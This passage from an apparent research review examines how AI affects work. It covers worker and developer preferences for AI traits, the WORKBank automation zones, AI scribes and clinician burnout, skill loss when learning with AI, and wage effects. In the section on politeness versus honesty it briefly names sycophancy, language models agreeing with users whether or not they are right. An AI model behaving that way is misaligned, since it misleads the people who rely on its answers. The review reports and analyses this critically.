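| Practical or imaginative | 2 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 10 |
| Explained or fast | 16 | 0.68 | 1.37 | 1 |

Only the gap over politeness is both widespread and large in both sets of ratings. It is widest in production, engineering and science, where a vague answer can waste materials or spoil data. The question asked whether a system should be polite "even if that means not being fully honest", so people who chose the straightforward system were not asking for rudeness. Ranjit and colleagues connect the result with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users whether or not the users are right.

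The other two headline pairs are much weaker. The gap over imagination is notable in just two sectors, production and transport, and the researchers classify real workers and developers as aligned on it. It made the list because the ranking averages only over sectors that pass the test, so a pair with two such sectors can outrank a pair with sixteen. The disagreement over explanations has a better claim to a place on the list, since it covers sixteen sectors and is the largest among real people.

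The tolerance result has a more basic problem. A higher rating on this question means a stricter system, so if workers wanted more tolerance than developers did, subtracting developers' ratings from workers' would give a negative number. But the gaps that Ranjit and colleagues present as their clearest cases are positive, at 1.27 in community and social service, 1.07 in education and 0.76 in management. Read literally, these gaps mean workers wanted stricter systems. Either the sign or the conclusion is wrong, and designers shouldn't rely on the result until someone settles which.

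Part of every gap between workers' and developers' ratings is also noise. Two workers rating the same item typically differed by about one point, and two developers by about 1.3. The average gap between real workers and developers ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 across the 12 pairs, close to the disagreement within each group.

It is also unclear whether the developers in the sample build the systems that workers use. They had to use AI at least weekly and work in coding, technical writing or systems administration. Most have jobs in software, data or IT, and a database engineer, for example, has no influence over how a chatbot talks to a nurse. They were also younger than the workers, at 37 on average against 43, and 64% of them were men, while 62% of the workers were women. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from age, gender or occupation. The study shows that many workers would rather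 have an honest system than a smooth one, a finding that is fairly easy to act on. But a survey of intentions can't show whether commercial developers build the opposite, which would require looking at their products.

### What workers say they would hand over

Enjoying a task is one reason to keep it, but people who are short of time may hand over work they like. Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, and named the database WORKBank. They recruited most participants through Prolific, and others through the freelancing site Upwork and through LinkedIn. Each worker first described their job aloud in a short recorded interview. For each task, workers then rated how much they enjoyed it and how much they would worry about their job if AI could do it. After that, they rated how far they would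 want AI to do the task for them, if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, the point labelled "moderately". When workers gave a 3 or more, their most common reason, in 69% of cases, was that automation would free their time for more valuable work. In 47% of cases, they called the task repetitive or tedious. So workers welcome a good deal of automation, even after thinking about their jobs and what they enjoy. But they were lukewarm or opposed for the other 54% of tasks, and few tasks drew a strong response either way, with 7% averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less.

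Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and tasks whose loss might threaten their job (−0.22). Tax preparers rated their desire to automate appointment scheduling 5 out of 5, while editors rated writing articles and newsletters 1.6. In the arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks averaged above 3. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious and added, "No content creation."

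Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts, mostly doctoral students and industry practitioners, rate how technically feasible it is for AI to do the same tasks. Combining the workers' and experts' ratings sorts the tasks into four zones.

| | AI could do it, according to experts in early 2025 | AI could not yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green light": 43% of tasks | "R&D opportunity": 13% |
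| Workers don't | "Red light": 32% | "Low priority": 13% |

The two zones on the upper row hold 56% of the tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks have an average above 3, so the zones apparently count tasks exactly at the midpoint as wanted. For the specialist, the formats would fall in the green-light zone and the copy in the red-light zone, but an employer could automate both.

### Where start-ups put their effort

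Shao and colleagues also used a language model to match the descriptions of the 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage start-ups, to the tasks their products would serve. They found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, which they describe as a critical mismatch.

Those two zones contain 44% of all the tasks, so about 44% of the matches would have fallen there if start-ups had ignored workers' wishes and spread their products evenly across tasks. The number of companies per task did not differ significantly between zones. Investors seem to have paid no attention to which tasks workers want to keep, and the start-ups clustered around software development and business analysis. Y Combinator is only one investor, and a language model did the matching, so the exact percentage of matches in those zones is weak evidence.

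Early use of AI also seems to have been a poor guide to where workers would welcome it. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of conversations on Claude.ai around the start of 2025. That figure is not adjusted for the size of the occupations, and small occupations will tend to have small shares.

### The Human Agency Scale

Workers and AI can share a task in many ways, and asking only whether a worker wants it automated misses most of them. Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale to cover these, sorting tasks by how much a person has to contribute.

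| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| H1 | AI does the task entirely alone |
| H2 | AI needs minimal human input |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | AI needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

H1 and H2 correspond to automation, and H3 to H5 to augmentation. The scale is based on what the person does, whereas the standard levels for self-driving cars are based on what the machine does. A higher level isn't better in itself, since few people would want to be an equal partner in a task like resizing images.

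H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. The experts thought that 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, consisted mainly of H1 tasks. Workers and experts chose the same level for 27% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts thought technically necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and a lower one for the rest. Public relations specialists, for example, mostly chose H3 where experts chose H4.

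Shao and colleagues interpret the higher choices as a wish for more agency than the technology requires, but the question was how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A specialist who thinks AI writes badly would answer H4 even if she wanted to hand off the writing. The answers therefore mix what workers want with what they believed about AI in early 2025, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. The question about automation avoids this problem because workers were told to assume that AI can do the task completely.

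### Workers disagree about the same task

An average can hide a great deal of disagreement, and here it does. Shao and colleagues fitted a model of the wish to automate that allowed for workers' age, income, education, experience and attitudes to AI. They then split the remaining variation into differences between tasks, with a variance of 0.066, and differences between answers about the same task, with a variance of 1.254. The share that lies between tasks is

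0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 5%

After accounting for those characteristics, knowing which task it is helps very little in predicting whether a particular worker wants to give it up. Averaging over several workers helps, but not enough. The survey collected 7,016 ratings, or about eight per task at most. With eight ratings, the within-task variance falls to 1.254 / 8 = 0.157. Real differences between tasks then make up 0.066 / (0.066 + 0.157), or about 30%, of the variation in the averages, and the rest depends on which workers answered.

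Shao and colleagues show that the share rises to 40% in a subset of 238 tasks. But they chose those tasks because workers agreed and felt strongly about them, which made a higher share almost certain. Patterns across hundreds of tasks, such as the one for enjoyment, should hold despite this noise, but the zone assigned to any single task may be wrong. A firm that automated a task because WORKBank put it in the green light zone could easily automate work its own staff want to keep.

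### Which of these results are out of date

The experts rated AI as it was in early 2025, and it has improved greatly since. They put mathematicians at H5, and one mathematician in the interviews called AI "useless at this moment". AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The list of occupations dominated by H1 is now better read as a minimum.

The same goes for Shao and colleagues' forecast from the ratings that valued skills will shift from processing information towards dealing with people. They ranked skills by average wage and by how much human agency experts thought they required. Training and teaching others ranked 21st by wage and 2nd by agency, but that result is based on four tasks. A skill's rank may have changed if AI can now do more of the tasks that use it.

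Workers' wishes don't go out of date in the same way, although they may have changed too. If AI could now do all 844 tasks and nobody had changed their mind, every task in the low-priority zone would have moved to the red-light zone, which holds tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep. That zone would have grown from 32% to 44% of tasks. The green-light zone, which holds tasks that AI can do and workers want automated, would have grown from 43% to 56%.

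Some newer evidence suggests that the link between enjoyment and reluctance has lasted. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI between April and July 2026. Each rated nine scenarios, one about work and the others about areas such as travel, health and household management. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, even after the analysis adjusted for how much they trusted the AI agent and how much money they expected to save. The analysis estimated this link as an average across all nine areas, so it doesn't show how strong the link is for work, but work was among the areas where people wanted the least automation.

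### Tasks that feel pointless

The anthropologist David Graeber used the term "bullshit jobs" for work that even the people doing it consider worthless. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, applied the idea to single tasks. They combined answers to five statements into one score: the task feels pointless, nothing important would change without it, it serves only bureaucracy or appearances, it doesn't contribute to the organisation's goals, and the worker would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider. The answers were consistent enough to form a single scale (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.88).

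When a worker's pointlessness score for a task was one standard deviation higher, their desire for AI to do it was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement, by 0.22 points on the Human Agency Scale. Processing loan applications scored as relatively pointless, unlike planning a fundraising event. One nurse found more purpose in ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests than in recording patients' vital signs.

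Ghia and colleagues reanalyse the survey used by Ranjit and colleagues, so their study does not independently confirm the other results. The two studies have the same questions, average worker age and share of women, and two researchers worked on both. Ghia and colleagues cover 202 workers and 171 tasks from 22 occupations, and rely only on real workers' answers, in 620 ratings. Their model controls for the task, so it compares people who rated the same one, and it finds that those who see less point in a task are keener to hand it to AI. That fits the wide disagreement in WORKBank, but it could also be that people who are fed up with their whole job might call everything in it pointless and want AI to do all of it.

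When a task felt pointless, workers preferred AI that was fast, simple, decisive and rule-following, and cared less about explanations or flexibility. If so, a single list of the traits workers want from AI is too crude, because the same person may want a detailed explanation of a diagnosis and none of a filing code. Ghia and colleagues also warn that some tasks that feel pointless, such as keeping records for legal compliance, still serve a purpose. They would automate such tasks only where AI can do them reliably.

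### Why drudgery and enjoyable work are both within reach

Workers can want AI to take over much of their work even though AI also threatens the parts they like, because whether workers want to give up a task is nearly unrelated to whether AI can do it. In WORKBank, the correlation between workers' wish to automate a task and experts' ratings of feasibility was only 0.17. In the comparison of exposed tasks with the rest, pointless tasks were about as exposed as others.

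The two studies differ on the direction of the small remaining link. The correlation in WORKBank is positive, so in early 2025 AI was, if anything, slightly better at the tasks workers wanted to hand over. Ranjit and colleagues find that people are slightly happier doing the tasks exposed to AI, and people tend to want to keep such tasks. WORKBank measures AI's reach by experts' judgment and Ranjit and colleagues by patents, and either small effect could disappear under a better measure. The evidence therefore does not show that the tasks workers value are "disproportionately exposed". Both studies suggest that enjoyment gives a task little or no protection from AI, and nearly a third of the tasks in WORKBank were ones that AI could feasibly automate but workers did not want automated.

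Some researchers already want to use these preferences as targets for AI development. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, a 2026 paper on how to weight the items in AI benchmarks, uses WORKBank's ratings as a proxy for workers' welfare. It scores each broad type of work activity by the share of its tasks for which workers' average wish to automate reaches 3.5. Pooling tasks reduces the noise in single averages, and the score gives workers some weight in deciding what developers improve. But workers may want to hand over a task and still be worse off without it. The specialist may want to hand over the market research because she is behind on four campaigns, and later find that it was where her ideas came from.

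People also seldom want AI to do all of a task or none of it. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who wanted any automation how AI should do the task. In about two thirds of the usable answers, people wanted it to help or advise, and in nearly half they wanted it to carry out the work; many wanted both. Only 9% explicitly reserved the right to review or overrule the result. In workshops described in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), 54 knowledge workers from seven industries expected generative AI to do menial work under human review and worried about losing skills. *From Tool to Agent* notes that such studies mostly record what workers want from AI before an employer has put it to use. Once a system is in place, people work within whatever division of authority came with it.

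## What happens to motivation, well-being and skill when people work with AI?

Researchers can find out what workers want from an AI system more easily than how it affects them, partly because the effects they find depend on what they measure. Within a week, a questionnaire could show whether the marketing specialist is less tired or more bored. To learn whether she can still write a campaign, researchers would have to test her without the AI, preferably months later. Only years of data on people in jobs like hers would show whether the job itself had got better or worse. Researchers have studied feelings fairly well and skill in a few small experiments. For long-term effects, they still rely heavily on evidence about older machines.

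It is also hard to show that AI caused a change in motivation or well-being. People who take up a new tool tend to expect to like it, and they may sign up when their workload is at its worst and would have eased anyway. Random assignment removes both distortions because chance decides who gets the tool. Comparing the same people before and after doesn't, and neither does surveying people about their AI use and burnout on the same day. Aidan Toner-Rodgers's paper on scientists and AI, widely cited for reporting a fall in satisfaction, is not evidence because MIT disowned it in 2025.

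### Boredom after the help ends

In 2025, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues published four online experiments with more than 3,500 participants. People did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). The researchers compared the quality of the work and asked people about their sense of control, boredom and intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake).

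People who used ChatGPT wrote longer, more analytical performance reviews with a more helpful tone, and warmer emails. But when they went on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%, according to *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, an article for managers reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who worked alone throughout. Shen and Tamkin (2026) note in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that the performance gains also disappeared once people worked alone again.

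An 11% fall is modest. Someone who would have rated her interest at 5 out of 7 would now rate it at about 4.5. Percentage changes on rating scales are also hard to compare across studies, because they depend on the scale's starting number.

The researchers attribute the drop in motivation to a loss of control. They argue that ChatGPT takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the stimulating parts, so people feel less in charge of the result. But participants' motivation fell when they went back to working alone, just as they regained a sense of control. If control alone explained motivation, the two should have risen together. A simpler possible explanation is contrast, since a blank page may feel more tedious after a task that took little effort.

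The right design depends on which explanation is correct. If people lose interest because they lose control, designers should give them more say while the AI is working. If they lose interest because working alone seems dull after working with AI, a firm could prevent the boredom by supplying AI for every task. Comparing these people with others who worked alone twice can't show which explanation is correct.

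The marketing specialist makes this switch whenever she goes from the AI's drafts to something she has to write herself, such as an apology to an angry client. Wu and colleagues suggest that managers put demanding solo work at the start of the day and AI-assisted work later, which would at least avoid the troublesome switch from AI-assisted to solo work. They also warn that repeated dips in motivation could lead to burnout, but this is speculation, because the experiments measured moods during short tasks that didn't affect the participants' careers.

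*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* addresses control more directly. It compares ways of dividing creative work between people and AI, and reports that several saved time. But satisfaction and quality could both suffer when people had only a passive part in the early creative stage, and the stronger writers may have lost more by being left out. If the same holds in marketing, the specialist would do better to set the angle and tone before the AI drafts anything than to choose among finished drafts.

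### AI scribes and burnt-out doctors

The best field evidence comes from medicine, where paperwork is a large part of the job. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites an earlier study in which physicians spent 49% of their office day on records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. They spent another hour or two on records in the evening. Many hospitals have therefore bought ambient scribes, AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to check.

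*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of working. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on each note than physicians working as usual. DAX users saved 1.7%, which could easily have been chance. Both groups reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion, although for Nabla the margins of error on both measures just reach zero effect. The trial's main outcome was time, so the results on well-being need confirmation.

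At the University of Wisconsin, 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part in a stepped-wedge trial of an ambient AI scribe. They all eventually got the tool, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The scribe lowered the main burnout score by 0.44 points, with a margin of error from 0.25 to 0.62, according to *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Cheng, 2026). *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the scale runs from 1 to 5 and that the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

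Professional fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points. The p-value of 0.04 was below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.025 the researchers had set because they had two main outcomes. The scribe seems to have relieved a burden more clearly than it made the work rewarding, and a design that relieves a burden may do little to make work rewarding.

The scribe saved time on notes, but its effect on work outside working hours is less certain. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that it saved 21 minutes on notes and 30 minutes of work outside working hours. When Afshar and Baumann dropped the most extreme 3% of readings, the saving outside working hours fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes held up in a similar check, at about 20 minutes.

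Studies without a comparison group tend to report larger effects. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. Some of that drop may be due to an easier month or to enthusiasm among clinicians who had wanted a scribe. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a 2026 review, treats such figures as less certain evidence and gives more weight to the randomised trials.

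Not every pilot found less burnout. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group whose heavier users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, but their burnout did not change significantly. Most of the doctors thought they were saving hours each week outside clinic. The researchers suspect the doctors misjudged the time they saved, which is a good reason to prefer computer logs to people's own estimates.

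Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that used validated questionnaires, covering 2,885 health professionals, but pooled results only in groups of two or three studies. In one group of three, the odds of burnout with an AI scribe were about half the odds without one (odds ratio 0.47). All three studies compared clinicians before and after they started using a scribe, with no control group. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new hospital would be expected to fall, runs from 0.06 to 3.82. A near quadrupling of the odds, at the top of that range, is unlikely, but three small studies can't rule it out. Most clinicians in this literature were also volunteers and early adopters, so almost nothing is known about the effect on reluctant doctors whose hospitals require the software.

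### Relief without much time saved

A 2026 trial of a different tool makes the scribe results harder to interpret. Chin and colleagues randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians in 42 specialties to 90 days with or without AI summaries of patients' charts, produced by a tool built into Epic's medical records software. According to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries, and with 10.5% by the third month. More than half raised concerns about accuracy or other limitations, and the share of detractors was 22 percentage points higher than the share of promoters. Yet clinicians who had the tool reported less burnout.

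The two trials used similar scales, so their results are comparable. Each figure is relative to clinicians who worked as usual.

| Tool | Time saved | Task load (400-point scale) | Work exhaustion (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot scribe | 1.7% of note time, not significant | −39.9 | −0.32 |
| Nabla scribe | 9.5% of note time | −31.7 | −0.23 |
| Epic chart summaries | 1.2 seconds per encounter | −27.4 | −0.24 |

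The scribe that saved more time did not bring more relief, and a summariser that clinicians mostly ignored brought nearly as much relief as either scribe. In a study that Gong and colleagues review, doctors' exhaustion also fell, by 0.33 points, after they began receiving drafts of replies to patients' messages, although the adoption rate was only 20%.

Time saved may be the wrong measure. A scribe could plausibly leave a doctor less drained, even if she goes home at the same time, because she no longer has to remember a conversation until she can type it up. This explanation is less plausible for summaries that nobody opens, unless many clinicians read them without clicking on them.

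The other explanation is that doctors know which group they are in. People who have just received a new tool may report less burnout, and people who have to wait may report more, whatever the tool does. Random assignment shows that getting the tool caused the difference in answers, but not that the tool's work did. If expectation accounted for the whole 0.24 points in the chart trial, it could also account for most of the effect of the two scribes.

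Some of the AI scribes' effect on burnout is probably real. The Wisconsin practitioners reported the largest drop, and they used their scribe for a median of 71% of notes, compared with about a third of visits in the trial of DAX and Nabla. This is weak support, because the studies used different burnout scales and defined use differently. A firm that measured only how its staff felt after three months would have trouble telling whether a tool was useful or staff were just glad to have it.

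### Learning a skill with an AI assistant

How people feel about working with AI can also be a poor guide to what happens to their skills. In a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small Trio tasks as fast as they could. Half were randomly assigned to have access to a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts, reading code and finding errors.

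The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic. The paper puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The standardised effect was 0.74, which is large for a study of learning, and a gap this big would occur by chance about 1% of the time if AI had no effect. The gap was widest in debugging. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to debug.

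The assistant didn't clearly save time. Developers who had it finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. All 26 developers with the assistant finished both tasks, but four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second, so the true speed advantage was probably somewhat larger than two minutes.

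Both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks. Those with AI found them easier, and those without it correctly thought they had learned more. An employer who asked only about enjoyment would have missed the difference in learning.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
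|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as the people without AI, and finished a little faster. This is encouraging for designers, because a tool could steer people towards such questions. But the developers chose how to use the AI, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The group with the best result in the table also had only two people. To show that a design protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign how people use AI, as well as whether they use it.

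*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that a sound test should measure people's unassisted work after a delay, on problems that differ from the ones they practised, and should assign conditions randomly where possible. The Trio experiment used random assignment and tested people without assistance, but its quiz came straight after the task and covered the same concepts. It shows that people using AI learned less in the short term, but not whether they would be worse developers a year later. Observational data don't answer that question either. In one dataset, students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it, but exams and homework differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about AI's effect.

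In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The pilots suggest that a firm can't count on its staff to practise unaided just because it has asked them to.

Shen and Tamkin argue that it still matters whether developers learn Trio when an AI system can write the code, because somebody has to notice when the code is wrong. The AI group did worst at debugging. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, which weakens this argument for routine code. But newer systems that carry out whole tasks also leave people with less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more learning with these systems, since they no longer have to think through what to ask. Anthropic sells such systems, and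 this result would not help it sell them.

This evidence concerns skills that people don't have yet. In work by Wiles and colleagues that Shen and Tamkin describe, consultants without technical training did data science with AI and could no longer do it when the AI was gone. Unlike the marketing specialist, they never had the skill, and the experiment doesn't test whether people lose skills through disuse. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people have already mastered while getting in the way of new learning. If so, the specialist would be in less danger than the graduate her firm hires next year, who will approve drafts without ever having had to write one.

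### What longer-run studies say about job quality

Language models have not been in offices long enough for anyone to study their effect over a decade, so the nearest substitute is research on industrial robots. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combined worker surveys from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on the growth in robots per 10,000 workers, for 14 industries in 20 European countries. Industries that buy many robots may differ from others in ways that also affect how people feel about their work, so the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the part of robot growth that some outside factor explains. The method supports a causal claim if the outside factor affects workers only through the robots, which is always open to argument.

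Nikolova and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of robots per worker makes people rate their work 0.9% less meaningful and lowers their autonomy by 1%. Food and drink makers would need about 7.5 times as many robots to match the car industry, which the researchers estimate would reduce meaning by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%. These larger figures are the smaller ones multiplied by 7.5. But 7.5 times as many robots is just under three doublings, so if each doubling had the same effect, the losses would be less than 3%. Either way, the effect on any one worker is slight, but it matters more across the millions of people who work in these industries.

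The average fall in autonomy came entirely from people with repetitive tasks. Those who worked with computers, and so had control of the machine, did not lose autonomy. The loss of meaning was spread much more evenly across tasks, skills and kinds of worker. The surveys reached only people who still had jobs, so they leave out anyone the robots had replaced. These robots weld and pack, so it would be a mistake to apply the numbers to software that drafts emails, though the point about control may well apply there too.

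AI can also harm workers' well-being before it changes their work. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's risks to workers, links fear of losing one's job to AI with anxiety, depression and lower job satisfaction. Two earlier studies discussed by Nikolova and colleagues differ on how much of the lower satisfaction this fear explains. In Norway between 2016 and 2019, Schwabe and Castellacci found that robots made workers in the area more afraid of being replaced, which lowered their job satisfaction. About 40% of their sample feared that smart machines would take over their tasks. Gorny and Woodard, using American and European data, also found lower satisfaction in jobs that machines could do, but they attributed it mainly to monotony and a lack of meaning, and little of it to fear.

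If Schwabe and Castellacci are right, an employee who expects an AI scribe or drafting system to replace her will feel worse however well the tool is designed, and only her employer can address that, for example by guaranteeing her job.

The survey evidence about AI is consistent with the robot study on control, and it also leaves the cause uncertain. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, which reviews 43 studies, associates job insecurity and algorithmic control of workers with strain, and tools that reduce documentation with lower burnout. *Human–Machine Collaboration Depth and Teacher Burnout* reports that teachers who worked more closely with AI were less burnt out, mainly because they felt more agency. AI may have given them more control, or burnt-out teachers may have had no energy left to experiment with new software.

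### What the helpful tools removed, and who got the time

Language models drafted text in both the ChatGPT experiments and the scribe trials, but people in the experiments ended up more bored, while doctors in the trials ended up less exhausted. The measures differ, since boredom was measured on the next task and exhaustion over weeks at work. The drafts also replaced different parts of the work. ChatGPT wrote the performance review, which was the whole task, whereas a scribe writes up a consultation and the doctor still talks with the patient and makes the diagnosis. For the marketing specialist, the equivalent of a scribe is a system that turns text she has written into a dozen formats.

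Some medical tools added work without removing any. Gong and colleagues describe a German hospital where radiologists read prostate scans with software that flags suspicious areas. Their reported workload didn't change, but the time per case rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, presumably because they still read the scan and had to consider the flags too. In a paediatric emergency department, an AI system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised the staff's workload score from 43 to 57. Tools that advise on decisions don't always add work. In a simulation, doctors using a well-designed guide to children's care reported about half as much mental demand as those without it.

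Physicians also have to check the notes that AI scribes write. In the trial of DAX and Nabla, physicians reported "occasionally" finding clinically significant errors in the notes. None of the 21 studies in the review measured the burden of this checking with a validated questionnaire, so we don't know how much of the saved effort it uses up.

Doctors using AI scribes mostly kept control. They had final say over the note, and in the trial of the two scribes they did not use the software in about two-thirds of visits. By contrast, users of an alarm can't choose when it goes off. More control was associated with better experiences in the robot study, the survey of teachers and the results on creative work. But none of the medical trials varied the amount of control while keeping the tool the same, so this is a pattern across studies that differ in many other ways.

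Another difference is what people do with the time they save, which few researchers record. Tan and Heng (2026) did so in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Trained observers used a standard timing method to follow nine clinicians in Singapore through 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. With the scribe, time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, and the share of time that clinicians spent in eye contact with the patient rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. Consultation length and total time per patient did not change significantly, so the clinicians seem to have spent the saved time on their patients. The study was small and not randomised, but it measured behaviour directly instead of asking people to remember it.

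A hospital could have filled the time the scribes saved with more patients, just as the marketing firm used the specialist's saved hours to run six more campaigns a month. The trials lasted only two to six months, probably too short for most managers to change schedules, so doctors and patients got most of the benefit in these trials. We don't know what happens to burnout when an employer fills the saved time with more work.

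After the trial, the University of Wisconsin extended the software to 556 practitioners. Afshar and Baumann report that the number who used remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Some of the scribes have presumably lost that work, but the trial's questionnaires went to the practitioners who received the software, and the results don't include the scribes' well-being.

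## Would firms and AI developers protect good work if left to the market?

Economists have a standard reason to think the market would protect good work. People accept lower pay for work they like, so an employer who makes a job worse has to pay more to fill it. Suppose the marketing specialist would write campaigns for $60,000 a year but would want $66,000 to spend her days approving an AI system's drafts. A firm that automates the writing must pay her another $6,000 or lose her. It will automate only if the system is worth more than that to the firm, and if it does, the extra pay makes up for what she lost. Economists call the $6,000 a compensating wage differential.

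If pay always worked this way, nobody would need to urge firms or developers to care about meaningful work. The employer who damaged a job would bear the cost, and tools that kept jobs enjoyable would sell because they kept wages down. People who never liked writing could take the worse job and the extra money. Jacobs gives a formula for the payment. For someone who values belonging, it is

premium = (weight on belonging / weight on money) × (belonging at work − belonging outside work)

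A worker whose only friends are colleagues would need a much larger wage premium to accept worse work than one with a close family and a choir. If nothing outside work could replace what a job gives someone, the premium could in theory be almost infinite, and no employer would pay it.

### When the extra pay doesn't come

The specialist can hold out for the $6,000 only if she has a better job to go to. If every marketing firm buys a drafting system in the same year, no employer will still offer the old job, and her firm can keep paying her $60,000. She also has to notice the change in time, which is hard when it happens one draft at a time and her salary is reviewed once a year. And if someone who never cared for writing will take the job at $60,000, the firm can replace her, so the people who valued the writing most lose it and get nothing in return.

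Employers can also make it harder to leave. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) gives the examples of no-compete clauses, which stop rivals from hiring a firm's staff, and training that is of little use elsewhere. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that gave employers far more power than typical workers, and hardly at all to technology. If that is right, a better-designed tool will do little to raise the specialist's pay unless she can also bargain.

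### A machine can spoil a job without replacing anyone

Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, describes a loss that can occur even where pay adjusts perfectly. He assumes that workers value both the usefulness of what they produce and the difference their own performance made to it. A machine that can do the same task doesn't make the product less useful, but it shrinks the difference the worker makes, even if the firm never switches it on. A specialist may still write every word of a campaign, but she now knows that it would have gone out nearly as good without her.

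The following numbers are invented, and all are in the same units of money. She produces campaigns worth 100 to the firm. Her best alternative job is worth 100 to her, counting pay and everything else. Without her, the firm could reuse old campaigns worth 20, and this is the fallback. The meaning she gets from the job, in money, is

meaning = 0.1 × output + 0.2 × (output − fallback)

which comes to 10 + 16 = 26. The firm can therefore keep her for a wage of 100 − 26 = 74, and it makes a profit of 26. Then a developer releases a machine that can produce campaigns worth 80. The fallback rises from 20 to 80, and her meaning falls to 10 + 4 = 14.

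| | Before the machine | Machine exists, she keeps the job | Machine does the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Her meaning | 26 | 14 | none |
| Wage or running cost | 74 | 86 | 60 |
| Profit | 26 | 14 | 20 |

The compensating differential works as in the textbook. Her pay rises by 12 to make up for 12 of lost meaning, so she is no worse off. But the firm now makes only 14 by employing her, so it replaces her with the machine, which makes it 20. It would not have replaced her in the original job, which made it 26. She moves to her alternative, still worth 100. Since she ends up with 100 in every case, the firm's profit is the whole surplus, and it has fallen by 6. Buying the machine makes sense for the firm once the machine exists, but the firm would have been better off if nobody had invented it.

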